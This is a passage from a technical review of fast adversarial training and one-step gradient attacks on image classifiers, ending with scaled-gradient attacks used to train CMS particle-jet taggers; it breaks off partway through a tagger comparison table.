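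In *SA-FGSM*, Benchaira and Cherif (2026) report a much larger gain from searching with simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one, and finishing with a single sign step. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, they report errors on 84.7% of images, compared with 35.0% for Auto-PGD. There are good reasons to doubt this result. The formula they give for the search favors a low loss, but an attack needs a high one. They also report errors on 95.0% of images for a CIFAR-100 network, or 5.0% accuracy, while Al-Najjar and Jelasity found an accuracy of about 32% when they tested what appears to be the same network with five restarts. Other recent improvements are far smaller. For example, Benchaira and Cherif cite a gain of 0.4 to 0.9 percent over Auto-PGD for ReACG, an attack that adjusts its search direction and step size.

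### A better search in the same box

Taking many steps improves the search for the worst input change within the box of allowed changes, but it does not alter the box. If the score is linear, the extra steps make no difference because a single sign step already reaches the worst corner. If the loss is curved, they find changes that increase the loss more. These changes are still clipped to the box the tester chose at the start, and clipping does not account for correlations between features.

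An iterated attack can produce a less typical input than a one-step attack. Suppose the two features in the curved example vary together like the bank's income and debt, with a correlation of 0.9. The failed one-step attack then makes a change with a Mahalanobis length of 1.03, and the successful iterated attack makes one with a length of 4.47. Switching to PGD or AutoAttack therefore doesn't answer the objection that the one-step attack produces combinations of features that hardly occur in the data.

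*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at ε = 8/255, the standard budget for images, and concluded that the test is unrealistically strong. As with exact rules between features, the allowed set should exclude these changes only if the real system runs such a detector.

Iterated attacks also tend to find changes that depend on fine details of the input. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. At ε = 16, the network classified the photograph correctly for 12.5% of the one-step attacks that had fooled it before printing, and for 40.4% of the iterated ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that iterated attacks also transfer less well from one network to another.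 Iterated attacks may therefore be weaker than one-step attacks against a camera or an unknown network, even though they are stronger against a known network with exact digital inputs.

To search a covariance-shaped set, a tester has to step along Σg, the covariance matrix times the current gradient, and clip to that set instead of the box. With a budget of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the worst change in the curved example is then about (0.29, −0.15). It raises the loss by 0.07, compared with 1.05 for the worst change in the box.

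## Training on one-step attacks and how it fails

Testing a finished network means running an iterated attack once, but adversarial training repeats its attack on every batch, the small group of examples used for one update of the weights. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. The sign step adds one more of each, so an epoch (one run through the training data) takes about twice the computation of an ordinary epoch, compared with about eight times for a seven-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network in 12 minutes with one-step attacks and 69 minutes with seven-step attacks, using the same additional speed-ups for both.

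The attack uses the gradient of the network being trained. Training can therefore lower the loss on attacked inputs by making the attack worse at finding harmful input changes, even though those changes still exist. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers found three forms of this failure: label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet and attacked half of the 32 images in each batch. A network trained with one fixed perturbation budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a new budget for each image, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. After training on the sign step, the network classified attacked images better than clean ones.

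| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step away from the true class | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Sign step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The sign step uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the change it makes to the input can reveal that label. For the bank's linear classifier, the attack lowers the income of every customer who repays by 0.2 and raises the income of every customer who defaults by 0.2. Suppose the bank records income only to the nearest half unit. An attacked income of 0.3 must then have been lowered from 0.5, which means the customer repaid, and one of 0.7 must have been raised from 0.5, which means the customer defaulted. A flexible classifier could learn to read the outcome from these shifts and get every attacked record right, while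 still making mistakes on ordinary records.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack doesn't. They re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack caused far more errors than they prevented.

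The effect disappeared when they attacked towards the class the network considered least likely, which doesn't require the true label. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable. For testing, they suggested replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. Training with that replacement gave almost no protection. At ε = 16, the resulting network classified 40.0% of images correctly under the ordinary sign step, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training.

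*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy even when the attack had no access to true labels. It suggests instead that one-step training bends the loss so that a small step in the attack's direction lowers it. The sign step also lowered the loss in the curved example with two features. Higher accuracy on attacked images therefore indicates that the attack has failed, but it doesn't prove that the network is inferring labels from the perturbation.

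### Gradient masking

Training on one-step attacks towards the least likely class removed the leak but did not make the network robust. Under that attack at ε = 16, the network trained by Kurakin and colleagues classified 73.9% of images correctly. Under the iterated version, it classified 1.5% correctly, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinarily trained network. Kurakin and colleagues still expected it to withstand attackers without access to its weights, because iterated attacks rarely transfer between networks.

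Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this expectation was wrong. They argue that one-step training has two very different ideal solutions. In one, no change in the box raises the loss much. In the other, the loss curves so sharply near each training image that the gradient there leads to a harmless corner of the box, while harmful corners remain. Both solutions give a low training loss, so minimising that loss does not favour the robust one.

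To see which solution training had found, they compared one-step and iterated attacks on Kurakin and colleagues' network, using 1,000 images. The one-step attack produced 19% as much loss as the iterated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The one-step attack did worse because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction, not because it had vanished; its average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

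They then measured error rates at ε = 16/256 on 10,000 images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Worst of 20 attacks from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
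| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An ordinary network makes the most errors under attacks that use its own gradient. A network trained on one-step attacks made more errors when the step was computed on a different network than when it was computed on the trained network itself. The trained network's gradient also produced weak attacks on other networks. One-step changes computed from that gradient caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for changes computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

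The last attack in the table puts a random step before the sign step. It moves each pixel up or down at random by α, computes the gradient at the new point, and takes a sign step of ε − α, so the total change stays within the box:

x′ = x + α · r, followed by x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′))

where r is a list of random signs. Tramèr and colleagues set α to half the budget. Each pixel then either moves by the full ε or ends up where it began, depending on whether the two steps agree. Although this wastes about half of the possible changes, the attack was stronger on every network they tried, because the gradient a short distance from the image was more informative.

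The same thing happens in the curved example, where a full sign step from the origin lowers the loss. If the attack takes a random half step first, two of the four possible starting points lead to the harmful corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the other two lead back to the origin. For the trained Inception v3, random first steps produce 64.8% errors, compared with 58.3% for first steps along the network's own gradient.

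Training on this stronger attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way classified more than 90% of digits correctly under the random-step attack, but only 18.0% under a 20-step attack.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so training can't weaken those attacks by distorting the loss of the network being trained. With two such networks, the worst error rate from transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Each batch takes less computation than in standard one-step training if the fixed networks' gradients are computed in advance, but convergence took about 280 epochs instead of 187, partly because the batches were smaller. The resulting networks remained about as vulnerable as before to iterated attacks and to the random-step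 attack when the attacker knew their weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues revived one-step training in 2020 by changing where the attack starts. Their version picks a random point in the box, takes a sign step from there, and clips the result to the box. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step attack and 10 restarts at ε = 8/255.

| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 50 steps | Minutes |
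|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step from the image, size 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The zeros come from a collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains real robustness and then loses it within about an epoch. Early stopping requires a developer to watch for the collapse with an iterated attack, and it ends training before ordinary accuracy is as high as it could get.

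*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse on CIFAR-10, at about epoch 23. Accuracy under iterated attacks dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who monitored only that attack would have seen a large improvement.

They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. If the loss is linear throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and the sign step is the best attack. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular. This is another case of gradient masking, but it appeared abruptly, after the network's gradients had been reliable for more than twenty epochs.

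The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

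### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by making the attacked images more varied, since the plain sign step always ends in a corner of the box of allowed changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving the results of a ten-step attack to the corners before training on them. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training, so removing the variety inside the box did not make the network less robust.

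They instead found that random starts shorten the change. With step size α, and ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, the mean squared change per pixel is 0.79ε², so a typical change is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over that shorter distance. At α = 2ε, the mean squared change is ε² because every pixel ends up at the edge of its range. Training with Wong and colleagues' random start collapsed at this setting.

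If the length of the step is what matters, a plain sign step of 7/255 should work as well as a random start. With early stopping, networks trained on that step reached 45.35%, those trained with a random start 45.60%, and those trained on a plain step of 8/255 only 36.35%. Shortening the step takes no extra computation, but the training attack no longer reaches the edge of the box that a tester will use. It also raises the budget at which training fails without preventing the failure. With random starts, training on CIFAR-10 worked up to 9/255, compared with 6/255 without them, and at 10/255 the networks had no robustness.

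Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that random starts also help a network recover, because they sometimes still lead to a harmful change to the image after the gradient at the original image has become useless. The evidence is a run without random starts that switched to iterated attacks for a few batches after each collapse. That network kept recovering its robustness, whereas training with random starts alone failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Switching briefly to iterated attacks adds little computation if collapses are rare, but it requires detecting them.

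### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. In the curved example, the gradient is (0.1, 0.05) at the origin, (0.3, −0.25) at (0.3, −0.2), and (−0.1, −0.25) at (0.3, 0.2). The second and third gradients have cosines of 0.40 and −0.75 with the first. The penalty would push training away from a loss like this, on which the sign step is useless.

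The penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate through a calculation that already uses backpropagation. This made one-step training about three times slower. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget tested on CIFAR-10, including 24/255 and 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs.

### Harmful changes at smaller distances

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the straight line from an image to its attacked version. Training on the sign step uses only the far end of this line. Suppose that at a fraction t of the full step, the loss is 4t(1 − t) higher than on the original image. The loss rises at first, so the gradient points this way, but after peaking at 1 above its original value halfway along, it returns to that value at t = 1. A network with this loss passes the one-step test at the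 full budget but fails it at half the budget.

Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they take the images that a network classifies correctly both before the attack and after the full step, and calculate the share that it misclassifies at any of 100 points along the line between the two. In a run with random starts, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when robustness collapsed. It was absent from about epoch 45 to epoch 72, and robustness returned. Then both problems came back and stayed. Distortion did not appear in training on two-step attacks.

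Their remedy varies the length of the change for each image. It computes the sign direction from a random start, tests a few evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. If the network classifies them all correctly, it trains on the full step. Testing each point takes one forward pass and no backward pass. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 200 epochs.

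| Training | No attack | One sign step | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Varied length, three test points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 44.3% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Two steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| Seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Varying the step length prevented the collapse but took about a fifth more training time than random starts alone. Two-step training was only slightly slower than this and produced a slightly more robust network, so varying the length saves little time. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training also collapses at larger perturbation budgets.

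A control experiment supports the claim that the step length has to suit each image. Kim and colleagues recorded the average size of their changes in each epoch and used it as the limit for every image in a run with random starts, which still collapsed. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that groups of images with large gradients collapsed first when the step size increased, so it sets the step size separately for each image. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that choose the step by reinforcement learning or from the similarity between the random noise and the gradient.

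### The remedies under one protocol

Papers on these remedies use different networks, schedules and numbers of epochs, so their figures are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs, with three runs per method. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Seconds |
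|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign step | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| Random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Larger noise, no clipping (N-FGSM) | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| Label information removed (LIET) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| Similar outputs with and without attack (NuAT) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| Iterated attack with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

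N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the box of allowed perturbations. It came within 0.3 points of GradAlign and took about a third as long, so GradAlign's alignment penalty isn't worth the extra time at this budget. Kim and colleagues' method reached 84.80% accuracy without an attack but only 38.33% under AutoAttack.

The plain sign step scores well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images. For a method that collapses, this is usually a version from before the collapse. The random start's score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. Several fast methods beat a version of iterated training that scored 44.33%, but the last row of the table is a fairer comparison because it uses weight averaging, as the fast methods do.

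Another approach that adds little training time is to change the norm that defines the training step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm using the lengths of the gradient, which prevents the collapse at 8/255 without random noise. Unlike the sign step, the best step under an ℓp norm with a finite p above 1 keeps some of the differences in size between the gradient's entries. The method takes 1.02 times as long as plain one-step training. With a noisy start and an added penalty for inconsistent outputs, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same benchmark.

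### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has returned to the idea that the attack's changes contain information about the label. Kim and colleagues' collapsed network had an accuracy of 84.5% on unaltered images and 95.1% under the sign step, so the attack corrected many of the network's mistakes. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced LIET in 2025, found that after a collapse, label information from certain images can transfer to others, making the altered images much more likely to receive the intended label. LIET uses such images to capture this information and remove it during training.

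In 2026, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compared the collapse to a weak backdoor, a hidden pattern in the input that triggers a particular answer. It also noted that the field still had no systematic explanation for the collapse.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during a collapse on CIFAR-10. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, updated after each batch to 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the new weights. With the averaged weights, the network's accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

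Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, measuring robustness and training loss along the way. For checkpoints after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so nothing in the training loss pushes the weights back. This is compatible with the label explanation, which concerns what a collapsed network uses in its inputs rather than why its weights stay where they are.

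The similarity between the one-step and ten-step attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. This gave some warning, but a check once per epoch misses it. Testing with a weak iterated attack can also be misleading, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method also penalises differences between outputs for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed in two of four runs without the resets and in none with them. With the resets, the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1.05 hours, compared with 50.49% for iterated training in about two hours.

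The result comes from only four runs, and Pan calculates that it is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. One run ended at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset an epoch too late. The resets don't work for plain one-step training, because the average drifts along with the weights. In one run, a network kept high accuracy on held-out images under the ten-step attack but lost its robustness on the test set, which the monitoring can't detect.

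### Larger budgets

These comparisons from 2026 use a budget of 8/255, and success at that budget is weak evidence of success at larger ones. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) tested four methods that do well at 8/255, including NuAT and the one that reuses earlier attacks as starting points. At 16/255, all four had almost no robustness.

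With GradAlign, one-step training can avoid the collapse at 16/255 and even at 32/255, but it takes about three times the computation of plain one-step training. Early stopping takes less computation but loses a lot of accuracy under attack. At 16/255, one-step training with random starts and early stopping kept 22.24% accuracy under a 50-step attack, while even ten-step training kept only 30.65%.

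The budget at which training collapses also depends on the data. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 with the plain sign step. At 6/255, training collapsed after three epochs with a random start but did not collapse without one, which is the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. However, they didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

Larger budgets also reduce accuracy on clean images, even where training stays stable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that this loss becomes increasingly severe as the budget grows.

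## From sign steps to scaled gradients in particle-jet classifiers

Particle physicists train jet classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. They add attacks during training to represent unknown errors in the simulation rather than an adversary. Work in this field includes the most explicit criticism that the sign step ignores correlations between input features, and a replacement that the CMS experiment at CERN now uses in training.

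### Jets and simulated training data

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN smashes protons together, producing quarks and gluons. These cannot exist alone, so each turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. A classifier called a tagger estimates which kind of quark or gluon started the jet. The usual classes are bottom (b), charm (c) and light, which covers the up, down and strange quarks and gluons. Physicists rely on taggers to study, for example, the Higgs boson, which decays most often into a pair of bottom quarks.

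Bottom and charm quarks form particles that travel a short distance before they decay. The tracks from such a decay meet at a secondary vertex, away from the collision point. A track's impact parameter measures how far it misses the collision point. A particle that travels further before decaying tends to displace several tracks at once, so many of a tagger's inputs are correlated.

The true flavour of a recorded jet is unknown, whereas simulated jets come with labels because each starts from a known quark. But each stage of the simulation, from the collision to the formation of the jet and the response of the detector, introduces errors. The tagger's efficiency, the share of b jets that it accepts, can therefore differ between simulated and recorded jets.

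Physicists measure the difference in collisions that are rich in a known flavour, such as those that produce top quarks. They correct the simulation with a scale factor, the efficiency in recorded data divided by the efficiency in simulation. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, shows that these factors bring the simulation into much closer agreement with the data. A tagger that was less sensitive to simulation errors would need smaller corrections.

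Physicists usually check a simulation by comparing histograms of one feature at a time. An error too small to notice in any single histogram can still matter if it affects many features, because small changes add up inside a network. In 2019, Nachman and Shimmin proposed using adversarial attacks to study such errors.

### A jet tagger under the sign attack

Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, tried this on a public dataset of 11,491,971 simulated jets. Their tagger had 184 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units. Some inputs described individual tracks, up to six per jet, and others summarised the whole jet, for instance by summing a quantity over all its tracks. The team standardised the inputs, used 72% of the jets for training and kept 20% for testing.

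They restricted the sign attack in two ways. It did not change whole-number features, such as the number of tracks, or the placeholder values that fill in for missing measurements. During testing, it also could not change any feature by more than 25% of its original value. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 40 and a value of 4. A sign step with ε = 0.05 would change it by 2, but the cap allows only 1. A feature whose value is exactly zero cannot change at all. The cap keeps changes inconspicuous, but it depends on where zero lies on the feature's scale, not on how well the simulation describes the feature. The impact parameters of tracks in light jets cluster around zero, so the cap keeps many of them almost fixed.

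The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For the b-versus-light comparison, this is the probability that a randomly chosen b jet gets a higher b score than a randomly chosen light jet, so guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 0.05, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.946 to 0.883. With the threshold set so that 1% of light jets pass as b jets, the efficiency dropped from 73% to 60%. An error of that size in the simulation would require a scale factor of 0.82. But the histograms of the attacked features that the team examined barely changed, and stayed within the 10% to 20% disagreement that physicists typically see between simulation and data.

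Longer training improved the tagger's performance on unaltered jets but worsened its performance under attack. A physicist who picks the version that does best on simulated jets may therefore pick the one that depends most on the simulation being accurate.

Stein and colleagues then trained a second tagger on attacked jets only, with ε = 0.01 and no 25% cap.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training on the sign attack |
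|---|---|---|
| b versus light, AUC without attack | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| c versus light, AUC without attack | 0.759 | 0.757 |
| c versus light, loss of performance under attack | 21% | 8.2% |

Training for robustness barely reduced the network's ordinary performance. The 8.2% figure, however, comes from testing a network with one-step attacks after training it on one-step attacks, and this kind of test has hidden serious weaknesses in image classifiers. The team looked for label leaking and found none, but left stronger attacks to future work.

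Stein and colleagues also examined how a large sign step, with ε = 0.1, moved the impact parameter of the first track. For the ordinary tagger, the attack pushed light jets towards positive values, where b jets normally lie, and b jets towards negative ones, reversing the physical pattern that the tagger uses. For the adversarially trained tagger, the shifts went both ways about equally often. They interpret this as evidence that the loss is nearly flat around each jet, so that no direction increases it much more than another. Gradient masking could produce the same result, since an uninformative gradient also has arbitrary signs.

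Stein's *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (2022) describes how CMS next tried the method on DeepJet, a larger tagger with convolutional and recurrent layers. According to the *HHH Whitepaper* (2024), simulation and recorded data agreed better than with ordinary training, and performance was similar. However, De Moor's doctoral thesis from the same experiment, *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm* (2024), reports that training on the sign attack made DeepJet more robust but worse on unaltered jets.

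### Stein's objection to the sign

Stein and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their attack did not fully account for correlations, because it changed the track features without recalculating the summaries that depend on them. Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, extended this criticism to the sign itself. The sign attack treats every feature independently and can only shift each one up or down by ε. These shifts are also fairly predictable, which makes them less useful for training.

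To see what information is lost by keeping only the gradient's sign, Stein mapped the loss around a randomly chosen jet. Stein varied two features, the jet's momentum perpendicular to the beam and its pseudorapidity, which describes its angle to the beam, and kept all other inputs fixed. Each feature took 500 values within half a standard deviation of its original value, and Stein computed the loss of both the ordinary and the adversarially trained tagger at all 250,000 points.

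The ordinary tagger's loss changed with both features, so an attack had one clear direction to follow. The adversarially trained tagger's loss was somewhat higher but hardly changed with pseudorapidity. Several directions raised this loss about equally, but the sign attack still used only one of them.

The map covers one jet and two features. Both features are easy to interpret but do little to separate the flavours, because the team weighted the training jets to even them out. The map also can't show what happens when the displacements of several tracks change together, which is where correlations would matter most.

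Stein drew two proposals from the maps. One was to add a term to the training loss that penalises large increases in the loss within half a standard deviation of each jet. The other was to keep the proportions of the gradient g and divide it by its length:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖

The scaled-gradient step divides the gradient g by its norm ‖g‖, so every jet's change has the same Euclidean length regardless of the gradient's size.

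### Whether the scaled gradient includes correlations

Stein writes that the new attack "will include correlations between features". The formula doesn't support this if correlation means how features vary together in the data, because it uses only the gradient at one jet. For a given network, the attack makes the same change to identical jets from two samples, even if a pair of features rise together in one sample and move in opposite directions in the other. A step based on covariance would differ between the samples. The scaled gradient ignores covariance, which is why it did only slightly better than the sign step in the example of income and debt.

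Because the network learned from correlated data, its gradient carries some trace of the correlations, but often not in a form that keeps an attack's changes realistic. In the bank's two-class example, the best weights were positive for income and negative for debt, so an attack that follows them raises one and lowers the other, a combination that is rare among customers.

The scaled gradient step does not preserve exact relations between inputs either. Suppose a tagger receives the displacements of two tracks and also their sum, with derivatives of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. With ε = 0.3, the scaled step changes the three inputs by these same amounts. The two displacements then total 0.3 more than before, but the recorded sum has fallen by 0.2.

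The proposal addresses the complaint about discrete choices by moving features further the more they matter to the network, so those that hardly matter barely move. The size of each shift also varies from jet to jet. Stein expected this to make the attack harder to predict and the distorted jets harder to spot in one-dimensional histograms.

### The Normed Gradient Method and its rectified version

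Stein's doctoral thesis, *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), introduced a working version called the Normed Gradient Method (NGM). De Moor, who helped to develop it, gives the formula. Written for a single feature i, it is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε · sᵢ · gᵢ / ‖g‖

where sᵢ measures the spread of the feature. It is the standard deviation of the central 90% of the feature's values, estimated from about 5% of the training data. De Moor then removed sᵢ to obtain the Rectified Normed Gradient Method (R-NGM):

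x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε · gᵢ / ‖g‖

R-NGM is therefore the step that Stein proposed in 2023. If the features are already on a common scale, the two methods are nearly the same, apart from the value of ε.

NGM's formula has no term for any pair of features, although De Moor describes the method as effective in preserving correlations. The spreads it uses are only the square roots of the diagonal entries of a covariance matrix. NGM also only partly accounts for differences in scale. For example, if two features have spreads of 4 and 1 and derivatives of 0.3 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1, NGM changes them by 0.24 and 0.08, which raises the loss by 0.104 in the linear approximation. This step has a length of 0.1 when each change is measured in units of its feature's spread. Another step of the same length, (0.38, 0.03), raises the loss by 0.126. To find it, the attack would have to multiply each derivative by the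 variance, sᵢ², and then rescale the result. R-NGM ignores the spreads and changes the features by 0.06 and 0.08.

De Moor argues that the spread can be dropped because the gradient already indicates how important each feature is. This argument is based on integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's output to its inputs. In the method's simplest one-step form, with an all-zero jet as the reference point, a feature's attribution is its value times its derivative. R-NGM keeps the derivative but leaves out the value, so unlike the attribution, it depends on the feature's units.

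There was also a practical reason to abandon the sign. De Moor tried training the Particle Transformer (ParT), a network that uses attention to relate the particles in a jet to one another, on sign attacks. Training suffered catastrophic overfitting, and the tagger also got worse on unaltered jets. Changing ε or the learning rate didn't help. Iterated attacks would have taken too long. Training ParT normally took about a day, and six attack steps per batch would have extended this to about a week, the most De Moor could allow.

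Training with NGM worked, but it both kept the gradient's proportions and made the steps much shorter, so either change could have prevented the collapse. In a tagger with 184 inputs, a sign step of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of 0.136, more than 13 times that of a scaled-gradient step with the same ε. Shorter steps postponed the collapse in image classifiers. Adjusting ε failed to rescue sign training, which is evidence against step length as the explanation, but a direct test would compare sign and scaled-gradient steps of equal length.

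### Comparisons on the same network

De Moor trained three copies of ParT on the same data, one without attacks, one with NGM and one with R-NGM. The two trained with attacks saw unaltered jets in half of their training iterations and attacked jets in the other half, where the loss also penalised differences between the tagger's outputs for the attacked and unaltered versions. For each attack, De Moor chose the largest ε that did not reduce performance on unaltered jets, which was 0.01 for NGM and 0.002 for R-NGM.

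All three taggers performed equally well on unaltered jets. Under the sign, NGM and R-NGM attacks, both adversarially trained taggers did better than the ordinary one. The tagger trained with R-NGM was the most robust overall. It matched the NGM-trained tagger even under NGM attacks, and was slightly better at rejecting light jets.

De Moor also measured the average length of the gradient over different groups of inputs:

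| Inputs | Ordinary training | NGM training | R-NGM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged particles | 0.05881 | 0.01098 | 0.00590 |
| Neutral particles | 0.01032 | 0.01518 | 0.00057 |
| Secondary vertices | 0.00133 | 0.00059 | 0.00023 |

R-NGM training reduced the gradient in every group, by a factor of about 6 for secondary vertices and 18 for neutral particles. With NGM, the gradient for neutral particles grew, which De Moor suspects is because the spreads suited those features poorly. Small gradients are weak evidence of robustness because masking can also shrink them. De Moor therefore computed attacks on the ordinary tagger and applied them to the other two. These transferred attacks did less damage than attacks based on the two taggers' own gradients, whereas they should have done more if masking had been protecting those taggers.

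This is better evidence than Stein and colleagues had in 2022 because it includes a check for masking, but it still rests entirely on single-step attacks. None of these studies reports an iterated attack with restarts on the finished taggers, so the measured robustness remains an upper limit.

### RobustParT and UParT

CMS used the new attacks to train two families of taggers. RobustParT is a Particle Transformer trained with NGM, without the added penalty for differences in output. Stein's thesis describes it as the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of a high-energy particle detector. Its successor, the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT), also identifies strange-quark jets and decays of the tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron), and estimates the energy of each jet. De Moor trained the first version of UParT with R-NGM and ε = 0.001.

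The formula is easy to get wrong from conference slides. Sarkar (2024), in *UParT*, calls the attack R-NGM but prints absolute-value bars around the gradient. Read literally, this formula could only increase features. A backup slide in the same talk labels the attack as FGSM. De Moor's thesis gives the correct formula, which keeps the gradient's signs and divides the gradient by its length.

CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares five taggers on simulated collisions that produce top quarks. The columns give the share of b jets each tagger accepts when it also accepts the stated percentage of all other jets.

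| Tagger | Attack in training | 10% (loose) | 1% (medium) | 0.1% (tight) | 0.05% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | None | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 48.5% |
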